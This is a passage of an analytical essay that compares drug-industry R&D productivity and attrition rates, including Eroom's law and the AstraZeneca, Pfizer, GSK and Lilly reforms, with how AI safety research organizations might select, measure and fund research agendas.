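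The decline from 10.4% to 6.7% is harder to attribute to method, because all three figures come from the same database and were counted the same way. Chancellor suggests that companies have moved towards harder diseases and those with many competitors, especially cancer, where the likelihood of approval is 4.7%, compared with 19.1% for blood disorders. The decline may have stopped, since Phase III success rose in 2024, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*.

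### What predicts success?

The best-documented predictor of a drug's success is human genetic support, meaning evidence that natural variation in the gene behind the drug's target affects people's risk of the disease. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) matched 29,476 target-disease pairs against genetic studies. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market. The advantage was largest in Phases II and III. It was also larger when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene, but the size of the gene's effect made little difference.

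Only 4.8% of the pairings in active trials had this support. If the average likelihood of approval is 6.7%, a ratio of 2.6 implies roughly 16% for supported programs and 6% for the rest. A company would then need about 6 Phase I starts per approval for supported programs, compared with 16 for the rest.

Researchers found most of the genetic evidence after the drug programs had begun, so it is unlikely that companies simply tried harder with the supported drugs. But this timing also leaves open how much a company would gain by using genetic evidence to choose drugs. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether the evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for diseases caused by a single gene.

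AI is a newer candidate. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled programs at small biotech firms passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for similar firms' programs without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programs had finished Phase III to compare. If AI had only pushed weak drugs through Phase I, more of the AI-enabled programs should have failed in Phase II, so the gain may be real. But the sample is small, and success rates for the whole industry did not change.

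Most of these firms used AI to design a molecule for a target biologists already knew. This could plausibly make a drug safer without making the target a better choice, which would explain a gain confined to Phase I. The financial benefit would then be modest. At the costs used above, raising the Phase I success rate from 47.3% to 75% and changing nothing else saves about $39 million per approval, or 9% of the spending on trials and review.

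Safety researchers have no equivalent of genetic support, and it took thousands of recorded outcomes to show that genetic support mattered. A funder can still ask for the same kind of evidence, namely that the thing an agenda proposes to change causes the failure it is meant to prevent. Researchers can test this directly for failures that today's models already show.

### Could a safety organization build an attrition table?

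An attrition table needs comparable projects, agreed stages and recorded outcomes. Safety organizations could agree on stages, but making projects comparable is harder. If an interpretability agenda tries four methods and one works, the success rate is 25% counting methods or 100% counting agendas, as with the antibody. The final outcome would also be missing from the record.

Even with perfect records, one organization would have too few projects. To tell a success rate *p*₁ from a success rate *p*₂, the number of projects needed in each group is roughly

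*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 10% and 20%, *n* is 196. A safety organization that ran ten agendas at a time, each taking three years, would need about 60 years to fill one group. Only very large differences would show up much sooner. For example, telling 10% from 50% takes about 20 projects per group.

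Drug companies also struggle to estimate success rates from small samples. In the study by Schuhmacher and colleagues, Astellas won approval for 5 of 58 drugs, a rate of 8.6%. A true rate from about 4% to 19% could produce that result by chance, so it is weak evidence of whether Astellas was worse than its competitors.

Short runs of failure are even weaker evidence. The chance of three failures in a row is 51% if the true success rate is 20%, and 73% if it is 10%. A funder who thought the two rates equally likely should raise the probability of the lower one only from 50% to 59% after three failures. It can be sensible to stop a project after a single result if that result meets its kill criterion, but replacing a research director after three failed projects is mostly a reaction to luck.

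Pooling records would help safety organizations estimate attrition rates. Paul and colleagues drew on records that companies shared through an industry forum. Twenty safety organizations with ten agendas each would have a pool of 200. They would have to agree on what counts as an agenda and register each one when it starts, or failed agendas would go uncounted.

An organization can use attrition rates to plan its hiring and computing budget without knowing whether any of the work will prevent harm. In the gate plan for a lie detector, the four stages took 1, 6, 24 and 72 person-months. Suppose the organization's records show that 70% of such agendas pass the first gate, 50% the second and 30% the third. An average agenda then takes 1 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.35 × 24 + 0.105 × 72, or about 21 person-months, so ten researchers can start five or six a year. About one in ten of these agendas will reach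 a trial with a developer.

### What could be counted instead?

Replication is the easiest outcome to record, because an outside team can repeat the experiment and see, often within weeks, whether it gets the same result. A high replication rate would show that an organization's findings are reliable, but not that they are relevant to safety. Counting replications would also favor small, simple experiments over work on large models that few outsiders can access.

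A more demanding measure is whether a method still works on the next generation of models without its inventors adjusting it. New models appear often enough to provide regular results, and a method that fails on each new model is unlikely to work on much more capable ones. The measure misses sudden changes, since a method could work on five generations of similar models and then fail on the first one that can recognize the test.

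Adoption by AI developers is the closest equivalent to a sale, because it shows that a company with a product to run thought the method was worth its cost. But a company may adopt a method because it is cheap or makes the product more pleasant to use, and may reject a good one because it slows the model down. The few leading developers also watch each other, so ten adoptions may reflect only one or two independent judgements. Work meant for future systems would have no adoptions until those systems exist. A funder who counts adoptions should therefore also record why developers adopted or rejected each method.

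## Seventy years of drug approvals: Eroom's law and the attempts to reverse it

Attrition rates show how many drugs fail, but not what the whole effort costs. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), the investment analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year from 1950 to 2010 by the industry's inflation-adjusted R&D spending that year. The ratio halved about every nine years. They called the trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because Moore's law describes the exponential improvement of computer chips.

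Drug approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year while inflation-adjusted R&D spending doubled roughly every nine years, according to the OECD's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Approvals per dollar therefore halved roughly every nine years, which adds up to a hundredfold fall over 60 years. Over the same period, many research tools, such as DNA sequencing, became vastly cheaper.

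The calculation compares approvals with spending in the same year, although companies spent the money on those drugs over the previous decade or so. But if spending grows at a steady rate, comparing approvals with spending ten years earlier would make every figure about twice as high and leave the decline just as steep.

A more serious weakness is that every approval counts the same, whether the drug cures hepatitis C or barely improves on an older one. Healthy years of life gained would be a better measure, but nobody can estimate them precisely for each drug. Financial returns stayed high until about 2000 because profits grew along with R&D costs. The industry therefore had market feedback all along, but for 50 years that feedback gave companies little reason to worry about falling efficiency.

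### Four proposed causes

Old drugs still work after their patents expire, and competitors can then sell them, often for about a tenth of the price. A new blood-pressure pill therefore has to be better than every old one to earn much. Scannell and colleagues called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because new songs would be hard to sell if they had to be better than the Beatles' and the Beatles' records were free. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% now. Companies have moved to diseases where research has been less successful, even if they still have plenty of ideas for the others.

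Regulators have also become more cautious. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Later scandals led to further requirements, which regulators rarely relaxed. Scannell said in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that this cause may need a new name, because regulators probably reflect what society expects. Most people would not want doctors to experiment on patients as freely as they did in 1950.

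Companies tended to respond to problems by adding money and staff. High returns made this affordable, and a large budget was a sign of status. Scannell thinks this tendency has probably changed somewhat since returns fell.

The last proposed cause is a bias towards basic research and brute force. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in patients. Success rates in human trials stayed flat for 50 years despite these tools. Scannell now attributes this largely to the fact that many laboratory tests poorly predict how drugs will perform in people.

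Nobody has established how much each cause contributed, but the timing provides some evidence. The industry adopted mass screening against single proteins mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, so screening can't explain the first 30 years of decline. A single new law should cause a sudden drop rather than a steady decline. The stock of good old drugs grows every year, which fits a steady decline better, and the OECD essay calls this arguably the most important cause. But health systems began to favor generics strongly only in the 1980s, so this explanation also fits the later decades best.

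People often say instead that the industry has already found the easiest drugs to find. Scannell and Bosley object that this risks being circular, because the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that companies now find fewer per dollar.

### The trend since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010, and the number of approvals a year has roughly doubled since. Ringel and colleagues (2020), from the Boston Consulting Group, found a modest rise in approvals per dollar. Productivity improved partly because companies turned to rare diseases. Many of these have a simple genetic cause, so researchers can identify the right patients and build better laboratory models. But the number of eligible patients per new drug fell, so the benefit to patients may have risen less than the number of approvals.

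Scannell describes the trend since 2010 as flat, with no sign yet of a lasting rise. Even a flat trend is a large change, because if the ratio had kept halving every nine years, by 2025 it would have been less than a third of its 2010 level.

Trial records also show some improvement. In *The endless frontier?*, Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020) studied 50,150 projects, each developing one compound for one disease. Attrition was lower for projects that entered a phase in 2010–2013 than in 2000–2009, although the change in Phase III was not statistically significant. Attrition was still higher than in the 1990s. The later Citeline figures in the previous section show success rates falling again, so the gain may have been temporary.

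The consultancy Deloitte has tracked a financial measure since 2010. It estimates the sales that large companies can expect from the drugs in their late-stage pipelines, and calculates the annual rate of return those sales would give on the cost of development. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reviews the results:

| Year | Projected return | What moved it |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% | Older best-selling drugs |
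| 2014 | 7.2% | A group of valuable late-stage drugs |
| 2019 | 1.5% | Higher costs and lower sales forecasts |
| 2021 | 6.8% | COVID-19 vaccines and treatments |
| 2022 | 1.2% | Approval of those products, which removed them from the pipeline |
| 2023 | 4.3% | Start of a recovery |
| 2025 | 7.0% | Drugs for obesity, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease |

These figures are forecasts rather than returns that companies have earned, and they can be misleading. The projected return for 2022 collapsed partly because valuable products succeeded and left the pipeline. The number of companies covered also changed, from 15 in Deloitte (2021) to 20 in the 2025 analysis.

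The recovery also depends heavily on GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the new weight-loss injections. Without them, the 2025 return would be 2.9%. That figure slightly understates the recovery, because removing the best sellers from any other year would lower its return too. The rise in the average cost of developing a late-stage drug, from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, is less ambiguous. Deloitte attributes most of the increase to more complicated trials and stronger competition, not to inflation.

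Deloitte recommends bold research, noting that drugs that work in a new way make up 28% of the late-stage pipeline but 53% of its projected revenue. Their projected revenue per drug is nearly three times that of the others. But the comparison leaves out drugs that failed before the late stage. If drugs that work in a new way are less than a third as likely as others to reach that stage, their advantage disappears.

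### AstraZeneca's five questions

AstraZeneca reformed its research twice. The first attempt, around 2007, followed four late-stage failures in two years and emphasized speed and volume. Pharm Exec's *A crush of Phase III failures triggered an R&D turnaround at AstraZeneca* reported that the company had cut two and a half years from its development time and expanded its pipeline to 157 projects. The company later calculated that in 2005–2010 only 4% of its compounds nominated for development reached the end of Phase III.

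The second attempt began with AstraZeneca's review of 142 projects from those years, a number given in *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process*. The company finished the review in 2011 and published it as *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014). According to Krol's summary in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (2014), the review found that the company had judged teams by how many compounds they had in testing, which gave them good reason to advance any compound that met the minimum standard. The company's drugs had an unusually high pass rate in Phase I and an unusually high failure rate in Phase II.

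In 40% of the projects that closed because the drug didn't work, the team said it had started without clear data linking the target to the disease, or a well-validated animal model. Hindsight may have made some teams more critical of their evidence than they were at the time.

The review also found that one project had seven back-up molecules, all of which failed in preclinical tests because of the same toxic effect. Back-ups at AstraZeneca were often only slight variations on the main candidate, so they did little to diversify risk.

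AstraZeneca then organized its decisions around five questions, known as the "5R" framework:

- **Right target:** how good is the evidence that acting on this target will affect the disease?
- **Right tissue:** does enough of the drug reach the place where it has to work?
- **Right safety:** is the effective dose far enough below the harmful one?
- **Right patient:** can the company identify the people most likely to benefit?
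- **Right commercial potential:** will anyone choose this drug over the existing ones?

The company added "right culture", which meant encouraging teams to seek the truth about a project instead of pushing it to the next stage. Scannell's interview suggests this is difficult because specialists often know that their laboratory models are poor but rarely admit it, fearing that the company will cut their programs. A friend of Scannell's had to replace detailed maps of a disease's biology with a few boxes and arrows because the board would not have approved the project otherwise.

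In 2018 AstraZeneca's researchers reported that the success rate from candidate nomination to the end of Phase III was 19% in 2012–2016, up from 4%. At the new rate, a company needs about five candidates for each success instead of 25. All of the researchers were employees and shareholders. The earlier review was also convenient for the company, since it appeared while Pfizer was trying to buy AstraZeneca and shareholders were deciding whether its pipeline was worth more than the offer.

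### Pfizer's reports

Pfizer had also reviewed its failures. *Can the flow of medicines be improved?* (Morgan, Van Der Graaf and colleagues, 2012) examined decisions on 44 Phase II programs. In 43% of cases, the researchers could not tell whether the trial had properly tested the idea behind the drug. If too little of a drug reaches its target, its failure does not show whether the target was a good choice.

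Pfizer measures success from the first human trial to approval, so its figures can't be compared directly with AstraZeneca's. According to Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate*, the company put its rate at 5% in 2015, when it estimated the industry average at 11%. It reported 9% for the period to 2019 and 21% for the period to 2020. Pfizer's *Breaking Industry Standards with Lightspeed* gives a rate of 18% at the end of 2022, nearly ten times the 2010 figure.

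The jump from 9% to 21% in one year shows how much a few approvals can change a single company's rate. Better choices made that year can't explain it, because drugs take many years to get through trials. Pfizer had also stopped neuroscience research, where drugs often fail, which would raise its average even if its other drugs did no better.

Pfizer also had fewer candidates. Scrip's *A Slimmed-Down Pfizer Sets A New R&D Goal* reports a drop from 104 drugs in ten disease areas at the end of 2010 to 54 in five areas a decade later. A company can improve its success rate while producing fewer drugs. If it replaces 100 candidates that each have a 5% chance of approval with 30 that each have a 15% chance, the rate triples but the expected number of approvals falls from 5 to 4.5. Pfizer's reported improvement is large enough to outweigh its smaller pipeline, but success rate alone is a poor target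 because it ignores the number of candidates.

### Did better management cause the gains?

Both companies began their reforms after unusually bad results. Results that are partly due to bad luck tend to be followed by better ones (regression to the mean), so some improvement was likely even without the reforms. *Reviving an R&D pipeline*, Pfizer's account of its turnaround, acknowledges that the company's productivity had fallen even more sharply than its competitors'.

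The 2010 industry model in the previous section gives a candidate about a 9% chance of getting through preclinical tests and all three phases. Suppose 20 companies each have 50 candidates with that chance. About three of the companies would have a success rate of 4% or less by bad luck, and their next 50 candidates would average 9%. Regression to the mean could therefore explain about a third of AstraZeneca's rise from 4% to 19%. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because each of those three companies would have only about a 1% chance of reaching 20% with its next 50 candidates.

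The pattern of AstraZeneca's results also supports management's explanation. Krol reports that after the reform, success rates rose in preclinical tests and Phase II but fell in Phase I. That should happen when a company stops weak drugs earlier, and it is less likely to happen by luck.

The size of the effect is still open to doubt. Few drugs nominated in 2012 could have finished Phase III by 2016, so the 19% must combine the pass rates of different projects at different stages. Before the reform, AstraZeneca had already chosen most of the drugs that reached Phase III in those years, so the reform could have improved their results through better decisions during Phase II but not through better choices of target. The number of Phase III projects is also small. AstraZeneca had eight in about 2007, and if a similar number finished in the later period, one more success could raise the overall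 rate from 15% to 19%.

The later projects may also have been easier. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objected that the data covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that new biology would be a better test. Genetic evidence and biomarkers also improved for every company. *Six decades of evidence*, a contribution to a debate about animal testing, points out that AstraZeneca changed so many things at once that its results can't show which of them mattered.

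Better management probably accounts for some of the improvement at both companies, but nobody can say how much. A stronger test would compare AstraZeneca with companies that had equally bad results in 2005–2010 but did not reform. It would also have to include failed reforms, which companies have less reason to write about. The next section covers GSK's repeated reorganizations.

The gains did not spread to the whole industry. AstraZeneca published its method in 2014, and any competitor could have copied it, but the industry's likelihood of approval was lower in 2014–2023 than in the previous decade. Either few companies made similar changes, the changes worked less well elsewhere, or other problems outweighed them.

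### Counterparts in safety research

Drug companies have a clear clinical endpoint and have changed how they choose projects many times, but as an industry they have only stopped the decline in productivity. This is a reason to doubt that a new selection process would make a safety organization several times more productive. It is weaker evidence that selection methods don't work, because choosing better projects can't change how good existing drugs are or how cautious regulators are, and productivity might have fallen further without the reforms.

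AstraZeneca could also find its mistake, because Phase II trials exposed the weak drugs its teams had advanced. A safety organization that rewarded its teams the same way might lack a comparable test and see only a long list of completed projects.

Given Pfizer's 43%, researchers should also confirm that a training method changed what it was supposed to change inside the model before they conclude that it doesn't reduce a harmful behavior. Otherwise, the failure may be weak evidence against the idea behind the method.

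Of the four causes, competition from effective older drugs has the weakest counterpart in AI safety. A blood-pressure drug from 1980 still works because human bodies have hardly changed, but a safety method can stop working when developers build a different kind of model. New safety methods therefore don't compete with a large stock of inexpensive, permanent solutions. They only have to be better than whatever developers already use, which is much easier.

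Cautious regulation has no close counterpart in AI safety research either. No agency has to approve a safety technique before a developer can use it, so researchers don't face the long and expensive trials that drug companies do. Stricter drug rules mostly made research more expensive, but stricter rules for AI models could help safety research by giving developers a reason to pay for it.

Safety research could easily develop the same tendency to spend more, with less to restrain it. Drug companies had some reason to reconsider their spending once their returns fell. A safety funder has no returns to watch, so it may come to treat the size of its budget as its main sign of progress. This doesn't mean that safety research already has too much money. The drug industry's figures are averages for a mature industry that already has many successful products, and extra money may achieve much more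 in a young field.

The drug industry's faith in brute force has the closest counterpart in AI safety, because AI agents can now run large numbers of safety experiments. Cheaper DNA sequencing did not prevent the hundredfold fall in new drugs per dollar, and cheaper experiments might likewise fail to make safety research more productive. Drug researchers discovered the decline because they could count approvals. A safety organization looking for its own version of Eroom's law would first have to decide what to count. If it counted papers or benchmark results, its measured productivity could rise every year while its contribution to safety fell.

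## Company case histories: autonomous research units, platforms and single-drug companies

AstraZeneca and Pfizer tried to improve their pipelines by evaluating each project with better questions. GSK spent much of the same period changing who did the evaluating. It divided its scientists into autonomous research units, which were small teams with their own budgets, leaders and periodic reviews, and hoped that they would work like biotech start-ups.

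### GSK's small units

GSK was formed by a merger in 2000 and soon split its early research into "centers of excellence for drug discovery". *GSK Tries to Mimic Real-World Biotech* (Senior, about 2009) reports that each center had 300 to 400 scientists and competed with the others for money. Each had to take drugs from the first idea to proof of concept, the first clear evidence in people that a drug works. After eight years, the centers had produced little. Analysts saw only one potential best seller among GSK's late-stage drugs, and it came from another company.

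GSK's new managers decided that the centers were still too big. In 2008 the company announced about two dozen "discovery performance units", each with about 50 scientists working on one biological mechanism. An investment board that included venture capitalists and chief executives from outside GSK approved each unit's business plan and tied its funding to milestones over a three-year cycle. These outside members were allocating GSK's money, not their own. Scientists in the immunology units could earn a bonus of more than a year's salary if their programs succeeded.

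Small units also made weak results harder to hide. The head of infectious disease research split the antiviral group into one unit for HIV and one for hepatitis C, so that a good year in one could not hide poor results in the other.

GSK executives gave differing answers about whether they would shut down a unit that failed. A start-up closes when it runs out of money, and a former GSK employee told Senior that nothing else focuses the mind in the same way. Art Krieg, who worked in a similar scheme at Pfizer, thought the safety net was an advantage. A start-up may have to put a drug into trials by a certain date or lose its funding, even if the evidence has turned against the drug, while a unit inside a large company can drop it.

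About 30% of the immunology group left in the reorganization, and the head of infectious disease research described staff as having "change fatigue" after years of new structures.

GSK closed three units and created four at its 2012 review, according to Citeline's *GSK Says R&D Productivity Up, But Story Is About Culture, Not Numbers*. In GSK's *Innovative Pipeline* (2015), the transcript of a meeting with investors, the chief executive, Andrew Witty, said that about two-thirds of the original teams were still operating. That is a loss of roughly one team in six per three-year cycle. Witty described the others as "recycled and renewed with new ideas", so some of them may have changed subject rather than closed.

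Three years of results are weak evidence of how good a 50-person team is. Suppose 12 of 24 units are good, each with a 40% chance of getting a drug to proof of concept in three years, and the other 12 are poor, each with a 20% chance. A board that closed every unit without a success would close about seven good units and ten poor ones. GSK's boards closed far fewer, so they probably relied on their own judgement of plans and early data.

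Witty said in 2015 that the units had discovered about a third of the drugs on show and worked on about two-thirds. Neither figure shows what the same scientists would have found under the old structure. Company-wide figures don't help much either. The 2016 review by Schuhmacher and colleagues divides each company's R&D spending in 2006–2014 by its new drug approvals. GSK spent $3.9 billion per approval, the fourth-lowest of 13 companies, but most drugs approved by 2014 must have been in development before the units existed.

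The units' autonomy is also doubtful. Witty told the same investors that GSK's two research heads had approved every decision to stop or continue a project. In Vivo's *GSK Woes Raise Big Pharma R&D Question*, a later review of the whole sequence since 2000, calls GSK's efforts "thwarted" and asks whether large drug companies should do early research at all.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Hal Barron took over GSK's research at the start of 2018. In GSK (2018), another investor transcript, Barron said the company had spread itself thinly across many programs and made decisions by consensus. Few teams felt they had enough people or money. Barron thought consensus produces a choice that nobody violently opposes, which is rarely the best one. Small units had not solved either problem, and they may have spread the company even thinner, since two dozen teams with their own plans will generate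 more projects than a company can afford to develop.

Barron's remedy was to name one person to make each decision, with advice from scientific reviewers and the sales side. GSK had made 65 decisions to end, partner or sell programs since April 2017, 42 of them for drugs already in human trials. This freed more than 400 staff. The total is a poor measure of Barron's willingness to stop projects, because the count began about nine months before Barron arrived and includes programs handed to partners, which may well continue.

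Barron also presented a grid for judging the people who make decisions:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Celebrate it | Celebrate it just as much |
| **Bad decision** | Luck, so don't reward it | At best a lesson; check that the right people are in the right jobs |

A company that rewards only good outcomes encourages its staff to choose safe projects. Barron gave the example of a strategy that raises the success rate from 10% to 20% but fails in its first three attempts, which are too few to judge it by.

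Barron admitted that the grid is easier to show than to use. After a failure, everyone involved has a reason to say that the decision was good. A company can limit this by recording its evidence and expected chance of success at the time of the decision, and by having reviewers judge that record before they learn the result. Outcomes still matter over a long run. A manager who claims a 20% chance each time and has no successes in 30 attempts has almost certainly been overestimating, since 30 straight failures would have only about a 0.1% chance if the estimates were right.

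Outcomes can also take years to settle, and a judgment based on them may have to be reversed more than once. Barron wanted the freed staff to work on programs such as a cancer drug, later named Blenrep, and an antibody for arthritis. GSK gave up on the antibody in 2022 after weak Phase III results. Barron had called Blenrep the one candidate in ten that works. The FDA approved it in 2020, GSK began withdrawing it from the US market in 2022 after a follow-up trial failed, and the FDA approved it again in 2025 as part of a combination.

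### Lilly's Chorus

Eli Lilly set up Chorus in about 2002 as a separate unit with a much narrower job, which was to take drug candidates to proof of concept and then hand them back. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008), co-written by Chorus's designer, Neil Bodick, describes a staff of 24 who relied on outside contractors for most of the practical work. Each of them worked on several drugs at once and couldn't follow any of them into later development, so no scientist's career depended on a single drug surviving.

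While Lilly's ordinary teams tested whether a drug worked, they also prepared for success by working out how to manufacture it and what form the final pill should take. Chorus postponed the work on manufacturing and the final pill. *Lilly's Chorus Experiment* (Longman, 2007) describes its first success, a painkiller that Lilly had shelved because a related compound was toxic. Chorus gave 35 healthy volunteers a liquid dose every half hour for six hours, which had much the same effect as a slow-release pill without the need to develop one. It found that the drug relieved pain as well as an established painkiller.

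Chorus was also meant to stop bad drugs quickly. Lilly had spent five years on a treatment for psychosis, including two after brain scans showed that little of it reached the brain. The team developing it argued that tiny amounts might be enough. Chorus took seven months to show that the drug had no benefit.

The method saves money mostly on candidates that fail. Suppose that testing a candidate costs 5 and preparing it for large trials costs 10. A team that does both at once spends 15 on every candidate. If only 20% pass the test, a team that waits for the result spends an average of 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7, so the same budget pays for about twice as many candidates, but the drugs that pass reach the market later. If 80% passed, waiting would cut the average only from 15 to 13, and the delay would probably cost more than the 2 saved. Harvard Business Review therefore recommends the method only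 for industries with high failure rates.

Most accounts of Chorus's performance come from Lilly or its admirers. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) reports substantial savings in time and cost over ten years. The trade magazine Pharma Focus Asia published an enthusiastic account after six years, and *Chorus hits high notes for Lilly*, in Drug Discovery News, quotes the Lilly vice president responsible for the unit.

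| Account | What it covers | Reported result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longman | The first success | 29 months, $3.2 million | Lilly's average of 40 months |
| Harvard Business Review | 19 candidates, 7 of them finished | Almost twice the speed, less than a third of the cost | Lilly's standard process |
| Pharma Focus Asia | More than 24 candidates | Just under 32 months and $4.5 million on average | Industry estimates of $15.2 million and $32 million for Phase I |
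| Drug Discovery News | 14 finished candidates | 6 positive results, about $100 million saved | Lilly's own estimate |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | From 2002 to the mid-2010s | 3 to 10 times as productive | Lilly's traditional model |

The comparison with Lilly's 40 months is misleading. A drug that passed through Chorus needed another 6 to 12 months for work that the unit had skipped. Adding this to the 29 months gives 35 to 41, so Chorus may have saved Lilly no time on the painkiller. The cost comparison has a similar flaw, because the industry estimates cover a different set of drugs and tasks.

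Chorus also worked on different drugs from the rest of Lilly. It avoided compounds that were hard to manufacture, which would make its results look better, but it began with four that Lilly had already shelved, which would make them look worse. Lilly could have compared the two fairly by assigning suitable candidates at random to Chorus or to its usual teams. Lilly as a whole won four approvals in 2006–2014 and spent $10.1 billion on each, the second-highest figure in the comparison that put GSK at $3.9 billion. The unit's reported gains therefore never showed up in the company's results during its first decade, though this isn't strong evidence against Chorus, because it handled only a tenth of Lilly's early-stage investment.

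Other companies were slow to copy Chorus. Roche had tried something similar in the late 1990s and abandoned it, and Wyeth studied Chorus but chose another approach. Chorus's founders later left to start their own company on the same model, according to Citeline's *Flexion*.

Steven Paul, then Lilly's head of research, told Longman the method needs an early measure that predicts the final result reasonably well. He would not have used it for heart failure, where many drugs improve the early measures but fail to keep patients alive. Chorus could make a test cheaper and help people interpret the results more honestly, but it relied on others to have already found a useful test.

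### Do single-drug companies push weak drugs forward?

McMeekin and colleagues argued that incentives will make a start-up with one drug slow to give up on it. In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Guedj and Scharfstein tested this on 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002.

In their model, a Phase II trial costs *I* and has a probability *p* of leading to a payoff *X*. If the company stops now, the drug is still worth *A*. A manager who acts for the shareholders continues if

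*pX* − *I* ≥ *A*

But stopping may cost the managers their jobs and make their specialized knowledge useless. If they value what they would lose at *b*, they continue if

*pX* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*

Suppose *X* is 120, *I* is 20 and *A* is 4. The shareholders would want to continue only if the chance of success were at least 20%, but if *b* is 12, the managers will continue even at 10%. In a large company the person who decides has other drugs to choose from, so *b* should matter much less.

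Guedj and Scharfstein compared mature companies with early-stage ones, which had nothing on the market and only one or two drugs in development. The last row below is the product of the two pass rates.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies | Early-stage companies with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs moving from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
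| Phase II patients whose tumors shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs moving from Phase II to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |
| Drugs reaching Phase III per 100 in Phase I | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The first three rows fit the theory well. Early-stage companies advanced more drugs, and those drugs did worse. The companies with the most cash advanced the most drugs and had the worst results, presumably because they didn't have to persuade new investors. The 3.2% rate is based on only one drug out of 31, but even allowing generously for chance, the true rate is below about 17%, half the rate for mature companies.

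Reluctance to stop can't explain the last row. If small companies had equally good drugs and were only more reluctant to stop them, they would send all the good ones into Phase II along with some bad ones. At least as many drugs per 100 should then reach Phase III as at mature companies, but only half as many did. The small companies must also have had worse drugs, run worse trials or lacked the money for Phase III. Lack of money is unlikely to explain the result at the companies with large reserves.

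*A Breath of Fresh Air?* (Arora, Gambardella and colleagues, 2007) supports the view that ability matters as well as incentives. Arora and colleagues followed more than 3,000 projects that began between 1980 and 1994. In their model, a company takes a drug into human trials only if the drug's chance of approval exceeds the cost of the trials divided by the expected revenue. A company with a full pipeline or a small market requires a higher chance of approval, so its drugs succeed more often even if its scientists are no better. After correcting for this, they still found that established drug companies did better than new biotech firms. Older biotech firms looked more like the established companies, either because they had learned from experience or because the weaker ones had disappeared.

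The correction assumes that commercial considerations affect which drugs enter trials but not which succeed. This assumption is roughly right. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite a study in which 12% of Phase II and III failures were for strategic or commercial reasons.

The result on cash reserves is the most useful one for a funder. A large grant with no conditions puts a group with one agenda in the same position as the cash-rich companies. Paying in installments would help, but only if each payment depends on running an informative test. If payment depends on reaching the next stage, the group will make sure it does, under the same pressure Krieg described in start-ups.

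### Platform and asset-centric companies

A platform company builds a technology that should yield many drugs. An asset-centric company forms around one drug candidate, and its owners close or sell the company depending on the candidate's results.

Moderna is the best-known platform company. It makes drugs from messenger RNA, which carries instructions that cells use to build a protein. Changing the instructions gives a new drug, while the manufacturing process and the fatty particles that carry the RNA into cells stay largely the same. Developing a platform like this takes patient investors. Moderna started in 2010 and raised more than $2 billion from investors and partners before it listed its shares in 2018, still with nothing on sale. In 2020, it gave a vaccine to its first volunteer about nine weeks after scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus. The platform suited some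 uses better than others. Moderna had first hoped to treat rare diseases with repeated doses, but it had trouble making that safe and turned to vaccines, which need only one or a few.

Drugs built on the same platform share costs, but they can all fail together, as can research agendas built on one premise. Each failure is also evidence against the other drugs on the platform, whereas failures among unrelated drugs are no reason to drop the next one. Suppose a platform has a 50% chance of working, and each of its drugs has a 40% chance of success if it does and no chance if it doesn't. If the first five drugs fail, the chance that the platform works falls to about 7%, and the company can save the money it would have spent on the rest.

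Roivant, founded in 2014, set up a series of subsidiaries, each built around one drug or a few, which could raise money from their own shareholders. The parent provided shared services such as finding drugs and recruiting managers. One subsidiary, Axovant, bought an Alzheimer's drug that GSK had shelved, for $5 million up front. Axovant raised $315 million on the stock market in 2015, and the drug failed in Phase III two years later. Axovant's shares lost about three-quarters of their value in a day, but Roivant survived because it had other subsidiaries. In 2023 it agreed to sell Roche another subsidiary, whose bowel disease drug came from Pfizer, for $7.1 billion.

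Axovant kept operating after its drug failed, although a single-drug company is in theory easy to close. It moved on to other drugs and then to gene therapy, changed its name, and decided to dissolve only about five years after the failed trial. It still had managers and cash, which gave it a reason to look for other work, as Guedj and Scharfstein's model would predict.

These cases can't show which structure earns more. People remember Moderna because a pandemic suited its technology, and they have forgotten most platforms that never produced a drug. Even for Moderna, the return depends on when an investor bought and sold. It went public at $23 a share in 2018, passed $400 in 2021, and was close to $23 again in November 2025.

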